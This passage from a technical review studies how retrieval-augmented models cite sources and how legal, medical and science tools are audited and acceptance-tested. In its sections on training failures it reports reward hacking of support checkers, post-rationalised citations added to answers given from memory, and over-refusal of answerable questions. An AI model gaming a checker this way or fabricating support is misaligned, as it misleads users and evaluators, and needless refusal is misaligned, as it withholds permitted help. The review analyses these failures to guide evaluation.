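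Zhou and colleagues call the result in the third row reward hacking, meaning the model raises its reward without doing what the reward is for. The evidence for this is weak. Accuracy was lower than with the delayed reward but no lower than with no faithfulness reward, so the result may only reflect a trade-off. The improvement in faithfulness is also uncertain, because the same judge supplied the rewards and graded the trained agents. The gain in accuracy doesn't depend on the judge, and it held up in three repeated runs, which averaged between 44.2% and 44.6%.

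### Better imitation as an alternative

Two methods from 2026 improve citations without any reward. A citation marker such as a bracketed number means nothing by itself, so *C2-Cite* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) replaces each marker with a token whose embedding is the average of the embeddings of all the words in the cited document. When the model is about to cite, it compares its internal state with these averages and picks the document with the closest one. Yu and colleagues report average improvements over FRONT of 5.8% in citation quality and 17.4% in correctness. An average reflects a document's subject more than its exact claims, so the model might struggle to distinguish two pages that give different doses of the same drug.

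CAGE, which Yan and colleagues published in July 2026, separates choosing the evidence from writing the answer. One model reads the question and five documents and produces a map that links each point of the planned answer to the documents that support it. If no point has support, the system abstains. Otherwise, a second model turns each point into a sentence with the citations from the map. GPT-5.5 wrote and checked the training data, which consisted of 7,800 maps and 2,300 answers.

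| Method | Writing model | ASQA | ExpertQA | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONT | Qwen2.5-7B | 61.0 | 51.8 | 46.3 |
| Trust-Align | Qwen2.5-7B | 68.3 | 52.5 | 45.0 |
| CAGE | Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1 | 61.6 | 48.7 |
| Ground-GRPO | Qwen3-4B | 64.0 | 49.0 | 44.6 |
| CAGE | Qwen3-4B | 71.0 | 62.4 | 48.7 |

CAGE has the highest of these TRUST scores everywhere, but the comparison is uneven. CAGE used an additional 9-billion-parameter model to draw the maps. When a 7B model did both steps, CAGE scored 44.0 on ELI5, below both FRONT and Trust-Align. Yan and colleagues also compared CAGE with a weaker version of Ground-GRPO. Sim and colleagues' best Qwen3-4B result on ELI5 was 47.9, which reduces CAGE's lead to less than a point. Their best result on ExpertQA was 56.0, compared with 62.4 for CAGE, but CAGE's score is doubtful because the three component scores that Yan and colleagues list for it average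 59.1.

The maps also work with models that a builder can't train. With a map, Claude Sonnet 4.6's citation score on ExpertQA rose from 53.8 to 90.9, but its correctness score fell from 47.7 to 36.7. The map model loses supporting evidence in about 15% of cases, and the writing model can't recover it.

### What goes wrong

A reward based on a support checker encourages the model to produce unsupported answers that the checker wrongly accepts. If all eight answers in a group are unsupported and the checker accepts each with an independent probability of 20%, there is an 83% chance that it accepts at least one. If it accepts exactly one, that answer gets an advantage of about +2.6, and training reinforces whatever features led the checker to accept it. Direct evidence of this in citation training is limited to signs such as SelfCite's longer citations.

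The evidence for excessive refusal is stronger. After imitation and DPO on the Trust-Align data, Llama 3.1 8B answered only 4.6% of the ELI5 questions, although 20.7% were answerable. Its TRUST score still rose from 44.1 to 47.9 because the few answers it gave had better citations, but its correctness and refusal scores fell. Sim and colleagues also found refusals that contradicted the model's own reasoning. When asked who has scored the most goals in world football, one model named Josef Bican, with 805 goals, in its reasoning but then replied that it couldn't find an answer. Adding a reward for consistency raised agreement between reasoning and answer by eight points on average and lowered TRUST by about one point.

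Rewards may also make answers shorter. Sim and colleagues suggest this as one reason correctness on QAMPARI fell when they applied Ground-GRPO after imitation, because the model may list one or two safe items and omit the rest. Their figures support this for only some models. Correctness also falls when a model answers questions it should refuse, but the number of questions answered can be used to separate the two causes. After Ground-GRPO, Llama 3.1 8B covered about 30% less of the expected material. Qwen3-8B covered about 5% more, and its score fell from 56.6 to 44.0 only because it attempted 505 questions instead of 295.

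Rewarding supported answers does not discourage post-rationalisation, in which a model answers from memory and then adds citations that fit, because a support checker can't detect it. Trust-Align's preferred answers and Ground-GRPO's citation reward both have this limitation. VERITAS rewards reasoning that appears to use the evidence, but a model can write such reasoning to fit an answer from memory.

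A builder can run the fact-changing test before and after training to see whether the model answers from memory less often. To discourage such answers, the builder could also make the test part of the reward, giving points only for answers that repeat and cite the altered value. The reward shouldn't penalise a warning that the value looks wrong.

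## Judging a system for law, medicine or science

Most of the scores and training rewards described so far depend on whether a passage supports a sentence, but professionals need more than that. A lawyer can lose a motion by relying on a real case that a higher court has since overruled, and a doctor can harm a child by following a source about adults. Researchers have audited tools in law, medicine and science, though some of the most detailed audits tested products from 2024.

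### Legal research tools

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, have long dominated legal research in the United States. When they added language models to their databases, LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and a Thomson Reuters executive claimed that retrieval cut hallucinations to almost nothing. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested these claims in *Hallucination-Free?*.

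They registered their 202 questions publicly before running any, so they couldn't pick only the ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, including some from practice bar exams, and 70 had answers that depended on the court or the date. Another 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The last 22 contained a false premise. One asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise reach someone's solar panels.

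Between March and May 2024, the researchers put the questions to Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters tool that searches only guidance by the company's own lawyers. They graded every answer by hand as accurate, hallucinated or incomplete. An accurate answer was correct and cited valid authority. A hallucinated answer contained a false statement, or cited a source that didn't support it or didn't apply. An incomplete answer was a refusal or lacked citations for its key claims. Another grader, working only from the written instructions, agreed with their labels on 85.4% of a sample of 48 answers.

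| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | Over 1 in 6 | 219 words |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 41% | 25% | 1 in 3 | 350 words |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | Over 1 in 6 | 175 words |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, which answered without documents. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI, but it gave few complete answers, and about half of those were hallucinated. Westlaw's rate was high partly because its answers were longer and a single false claim was enough to fail an answer. With 202 questions, the 95% interval is about 12% to 23% for Lexis+ AI's rate of 17% and about 27% to 40% for Westlaw's rate of 33%, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap between them.

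Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions and do not present these rates as estimates for everyday use. The tools have also changed. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) calls the study outdated and criticises people who still cite it against the vendors. The objection is fair when the percentages are quoted as current, but the study is still a useful catalogue of errors to test for.

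The newer evidence is much more limited. Vaquill (2026), which sells a competing product, reports that legal and general AI tools scored within about four points of each other, and roughly seven points above a baseline of lawyers, in an October 2025 benchmark by the testing company Vals AI. Westlaw and Lexis declined to take part, so the benchmark can't show whether their products have improved. beSpacific's *Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a court found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel, apparently after August 2025. The case shows that lawyers still need to check such work, but one brief can't establish an error rate.

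### Medical answers

Researchers at Stanford developed SourceCheckup, which appeared in *Nature Communications* in 2025, to check medical citations automatically. It works in four steps:

1. Generate medical questions like those that people ask on medical forums.
2. Collect a model's answer to each question, with its sources.
3. Split the answer into single statements.
4. Have GPT-4 judge whether the sources support each statement.

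Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) describes an early version that covered five models and 1,200 questions. GPT-4's verdicts agreed with the physicians' consensus more often than the physicians agreed with one another. This is good evidence that GPT-4 could stand in for a doctor in judging whether a source supports a claim, at least on those questions, but not that it could judge whether a treatment suits a patient.

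According to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, SourceCheckup found that answers with working links were not always fully supported, even when the model had retrieval. The October 2026 audit of Google's medical summaries found support for fewer than half of the statements it could score, which suggests that the problem persists.

Two other studies from 2026 compare clinical products with general models. The first, published in *Nature Medicine* and described in CED Clinic's *General Purpose AI Models Beat Clinical AI Tools in Medical Study*, compared GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with two tools for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. The test had 500 medical exam questions, 500 items from a health benchmark and 100 real clinical queries. Twelve practising US clinicians graded the answers to the real queries without knowing which system had written them. The general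 models did better on all three parts.

The makers of both clinical products objected, as Spichak (2026) reports in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*. OpenEvidence's co-founder pointed to data contamination, meaning that test questions may have been in a model's training data. UpToDate's maker called the sample limited and impossible to reproduce. Contamination is a serious concern for published exam questions but less so for the 100 real queries, because the researchers released only samples of those. Withholding the rest also prevents anyone else from repeating the test.

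The other study, Feng (2026), *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, reached the opposite conclusion, according to iatroX's *OpenEvidence vs ChatGPT and the Frontier Models*. Its questions came from OpenEvidence's users, and 149 physicians graded the answers, each within their own specialty. They scored source quality and how easily a reader could verify the answer, as well as accuracy, usefulness and completeness. The *Nature Medicine* study emphasised correctness, completeness, safety and clarity.

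The studies used different questions, graders and criteria, so nobody can tell which difference reversed the ranking. A hospital choosing a product would learn more by testing the products on a small set of its own doctors' questions than by trying to decide which study was right.

OpenEvidence seems at least to cite real documents. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of eleven studies published between 2024 and 2026, found that the system avoided fabricated citations. It performed best on questions with a clear guideline, but its accuracy varied in complex cases.

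### Answers from the scientific literature

In *OpenScholar*, Asai, He and colleagues (2024) built an open system that answers research questions from 45 million papers. It retrieves passages, writes a draft, criticises the draft and revises it, sometimes after another search. Finally, it adds citations to claims that lack them. This step raised citation F1 on computer science questions from 30.6 to 39.5 when GPT-4o wrote the answers.

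Doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers wrote 108 questions in computer science, physics and biomedicine and answered them with citations. They could use search engines but not language models, and took 56 minutes per question on average. Sixteen experts then compared these answers with a system's. Twelve of them had also written answers, but nobody graded their own question. The first three columns of figures give the experts' preferences in per cent, and the last gives an automatic citation score on the same questions.

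| System | System preferred | Tie | Human preferred | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without retrieval | 31.9 | 13.8 | 54.2 | 0.7 |
| OpenScholar with a tuned 8B model | 50.8 | 12.3 | 36.9 | 42.8 |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 70.0 | 6.8 | 23.2 | 37.5 |

The experts liked OpenScholar with GPT-4o best, although its citation score was lower than the small model's. They had little chance to notice the difference, because they spent an average of five minutes on each comparison, too little time to read two long answers and open many of the cited papers. When Asai and colleagues analysed 59 of the experts' written explanations, 29% mentioned how much the answer covered and only 9% mentioned citations. The automatic score may also be too strict, because it counts a sentence as unsupported when the supporting citation is in the sentence next to it.

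OpenScholar's answers were about twice as long as the human ones, which could have impressed the experts. For 50 of the questions, the researchers shortened the GPT-4o version's answers to roughly human length. The experts still preferred the shortened answers or called a tie in 75% of cases, so length alone can't explain the result. The small model's lead is less certain. Counting each question once, it had about 55 wins and 40 losses, a gap that two equally good sets of answers would match or exceed about 15% of the time.

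The study has since appeared in *Nature*, and the researchers do not think such systems can fully automate literature reviews (Nature Asia, 2026). The models it tested, however, are from 2024. GPT-4o's worst fault in that comparison was inventing references. In computer science, 79% of the papers it cited did not exist, and in biomedicine the figure was 95%. Newer systems with search invent far fewer, but deep research agents still produce dead and fabricated links.

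### Correct citations that mislead

A support checker normally receives a sentence and the passage it cites. It often lacks the information needed to determine whether the passage still applies, or whether it applies to this user.

Law has the clearest documented cases. When asked about abortion law, Lexis+ AI gave the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* as current. This was wrong because the US Supreme Court overruled *Casey* in 2022, although the later case that Lexis+ AI cited describes the test and has not itself been overturned. Another answer stated that Missouri makes unauthorised camping on state land a misdemeanour and cited *Byrd v. State*. The opinion in that case describes the law, but the court struck it down. A checker that received only the passage describing the law would accept the answer.

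Courts also differ in authority. In one answer, Westlaw's tool correctly described a ruling by a panel of a federal appeals court but credited it to the full court, which had overruled the panel. Magesh and colleagues found that legal authority from the wrong court, place or time contributed to 38% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations, 34% of Ask Practical Law AI's and 23% of Westlaw's.

A filter can even make such errors harder to find. Westlaw flags cases that are no longer good law, and its tool sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the system wrote the sentence first and then suppressed the flagged citation, which would leave the error in place without the citation that could have alerted a reader to it.

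The medical equivalent is a source about different patients. In a constructed example, a doctor asks whether a drug is suitable for a pregnant woman with high blood pressure. The system answers "The drug lowers blood pressure (A)", and passage A reports a trial that excluded pregnant women. The passage supports the sentence, but the doctor may read it as a yes. To detect this problem, a checker needs the question and information about who took part in the trial. *When fluency outpaces provenance* separates whether a source fits the user's situation from whether it exists and supports the claim.

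In science, a common risk is that the model reports an association as a cause. Suppose a paper reports that people who drank more coffee had fewer strokes, and the model answers "Coffee prevents strokes". Coffee drinkers may differ from other people in age, income or health, so the paper doesn't establish that coffee made the difference. A good checker should reject the sentence, but one that relies heavily on similar wording could accept it. If the paper's own summary uses the word "prevents", even a perfect checker will accept the sentence, because the fault is in the source.

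| Field | What the checker may accept | What it needs as well |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A rule from a real case | The court, the date and any later decision that overrules the case |
| Medicine | A finding about other patients | The user's question, and the age, condition and treatment of the people studied |
| Science | A causal claim from an observational study | The study's design, and a separate check of words such as "causes" and "prevents" |

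A builder can store most of this information with each passage and give it to both the answering model and the checker. An automatic rule can then flag an overruled case, but matching a patient to a trial often takes an expert's judgement.

### An acceptance test

An organisation should test a system before it relies on it. The six steps below apply to all three fields.

1. **Collect real questions.** Draw a random sample from what the intended users ask, because the two medical studies suggest that the source of the questions can affect which product wins. Add a separate set of traps, such as recently overruled cases, unusual patients, false premises and questions that the collection can't answer. Report the two sets separately, since only the random sample can estimate the everyday error rate. Fix both sets before running any system, and keep some questions away from vendors until the final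 test.

2. **Have experts mark the needed evidence.** They should do this before they see any answers, and list both the facts that a good answer must contain and the sources that establish them. For one set of OpenScholar's questions, experts listed an average of 4.4 such points per question and separated the essential ones from the merely useful. Even so, when two experts wrote separate lists for the same ten questions, the resulting scores for four AI systems correlated at only about 0.6. Two experts should therefore write and reconcile the lists, at least for a sample.

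3. **Grade truth and support separately.** Hide the name of the system from the graders. Magesh and colleagues graded support only for correct answers, so their labels can't show how many false answers accurately repeated a source. Grading both for every important claim tells the builder what to repair:

| | The source supports the claim | The source does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| True | Accept it, if the source applies to the case | Find a better citation |
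| False | Correct or remove the source, or retrieve a better one | Correct the answering model or delete the claim |

4. **Weight errors by harm.** Agree on the weights before seeing the results, and count a dangerous omission as an error. Suppose a minor error costs 1 point and a serious one costs 10:

| | Minor errors | Serious errors | All errors | Harm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 20 | 2 | 22 | 40 |
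| System B | 5 | 6 | 11 | 65 |

System B makes half as many errors as System A but does more harm. The ranking depends on the weights, and A is better only if a serious error counts for more than 3.75 minor ones. The report should therefore give separate counts of serious and minor errors as well as the total.

5. **Compare with the alternatives.** Give the same questions to a current general model that can search or read the same documents. Magesh and colleagues compared the legal tools with a GPT-4 that had no documents, so their comparison can't separate the benefit of a specialised product from that of retrieval. Have experts answer some of the questions with their usual tools too, and record how long everyone takes, including the time to check the system's answers. A tool that makes slightly more errors than an expert may still be useful for a first search, but not for a final answer.

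6. **Retest after changes.** Magesh and colleagues noticed the answers changing during their study, particularly those from Lexis+ AI. Repeat a fixed part of the test whenever the model, the prompt or the retriever changes, and add new questions whenever a court overrules a case or a guideline changes. Ask vendors to announce updates, and run a few questions every month in case they don't.

### How many questions are enough

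Suppose the graders find serious errors in 10 of 200 answers. The observed rate p is 5%, but a different sample of questions would give a different rate. The Wilson interval, a standard method for small percentages, gives a plausible range. With n questions and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

For p = 0.05 and n = 200, the result is 0.058 ± 0.031, or about 2.7% to 9.0%. The system may therefore make a serious error in as few as one answer in 37 or as many as one in 11.

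A system that makes no serious errors on a test may still make them in use. If its true rate of serious errors is p, the chance of none in 100 answers is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3%, so 100 answers without a serious error are still compatible with a rate of nearly 3%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 299 answers without a serious error.

An organisation that sets a maximum rate of serious errors should decide before testing how many it will accept. For 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, a system may make at most four serious errors in 200 answers. A system with a true rate of 2% would fail this test more than a third of the time. With a larger sample, the organisation would reject fewer good systems without accepting more bad ones.

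Counting sentences instead of answers overstates the sample size, because sentences in one answer share a question, a set of passages and often a misunderstanding. If each of the 200 answers has five sentences, the tester has 1,000 sentences to grade but fewer than 1,000 independent results. When the system retrieves a guideline for the wrong disease, for example, all five sentences may be wrong for the same reason, and the tester learns little from grading the other four after the first.

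A rough correction divides the number of sentences by the design effect:

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of sentences per answer, and ρ measures how similar the grades within an answer are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The table assumes ρ = 0.3 and errors in 5% of sentences.

| Test | Sentences | Design effect | Equivalent independent sentences | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
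| Wrongly treated as independent | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.4 points |
| 200 answers of 5 sentences | 1,000 | 2.2 | 455 | 2.0 points |
| 40 answers of 25 sentences | 1,000 | 8.2 | 122 | 3.9 points |

The tester can calculate a 95% interval for the error rate without knowing ρ. A computer draws whole questions at random from the test, with replacement, keeping all the sentences that belong to each one, and recalculates the error rate. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives the interval. The same caution applies to several grades of one answer. The *Nature Medicine* study has 1,800 clinician annotations, but they cover only 100 queries. More graders make the verdict on each answer more reliable, but they don't show how the system handles other questions.

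Two systems should answer the same questions so that the tester can pair their results, as in the comparison of clean and damaged evidence. If a specialist tool makes serious errors on 10 of 200 questions and a general model on 20, including five questions where both fail, the difference is 5 percentage points with a margin of error of about 4.3 points, which is just enough to favour the specialist.

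### Relying on users to check

Vendors often advise users to verify answers, and many organisations rely on this as their last safeguard. It works only if users open the sources, read enough of them and recognise the error.

*Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care* reports interviews with primary care doctors in the United States and the Netherlands, who said they checked models' answers in several ways. Some relied on their own knowledge or gut feeling, reread the answer or challenged the model with more questions. One preferred Perplexity because it lists its sources, and looked at which ones it had used. Checking references gave doctors a sense of security. But interviews can't establish how often people check on a busy day, and looking at where a source comes from is much quicker than reading it to see whether it supports the claim.

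Checking a model's answers thoroughly takes time. In *Using Large Language Models to Address Contextual Questions in Systematic Reviews*, researchers asked models the background questions from published evidence reviews. The models answered within seconds, but the researchers took between 10 and 60 minutes per review to evaluate and fact-check the answers. Most of those models gave no citations, so a system with precise citations should be quicker to check. In the earlier comparison by Slobodkin and colleagues, people needed only about half a minute per answer when citations pointed to short spans. But a lawyer who wants to know whether a case is still good law has to look beyond the cited passage.

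Professional rules require lawyers to supervise the tools they use. Magesh and colleagues point out that lawyers who verify every claim and citation lose much of the time the tool was meant to save, while those who don't may neglect their duties.

An organisation can measure how many of the system's errors its users catch. It can record how often they open citations during a trial, then give them answers with known errors, in a setting where no client or patient could be harmed, and count how many they catch. Suppose that 5% of answers contain a serious error, and that users open the relevant source for 40% of those and recognise the error in 80% of the cases where they do. They would catch 32% of the errors, so 3.4% of all answers would contain a serious error that they miss. The organisation should therefore base its acceptance test on the system's answers before anyone corrects them, and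 assume that users will catch no larger a share of errors than they did in the trial.

For high-risk answers, the organisation can require a named person to open the source and record the passage that supports the claim. In law, that person should also record whether the case is still valid, and in medicine, whether the patients in the study resemble the patient the question is about. This takes longer than following a general instruction to verify, so it makes sense to reserve it for claims that someone will act on.
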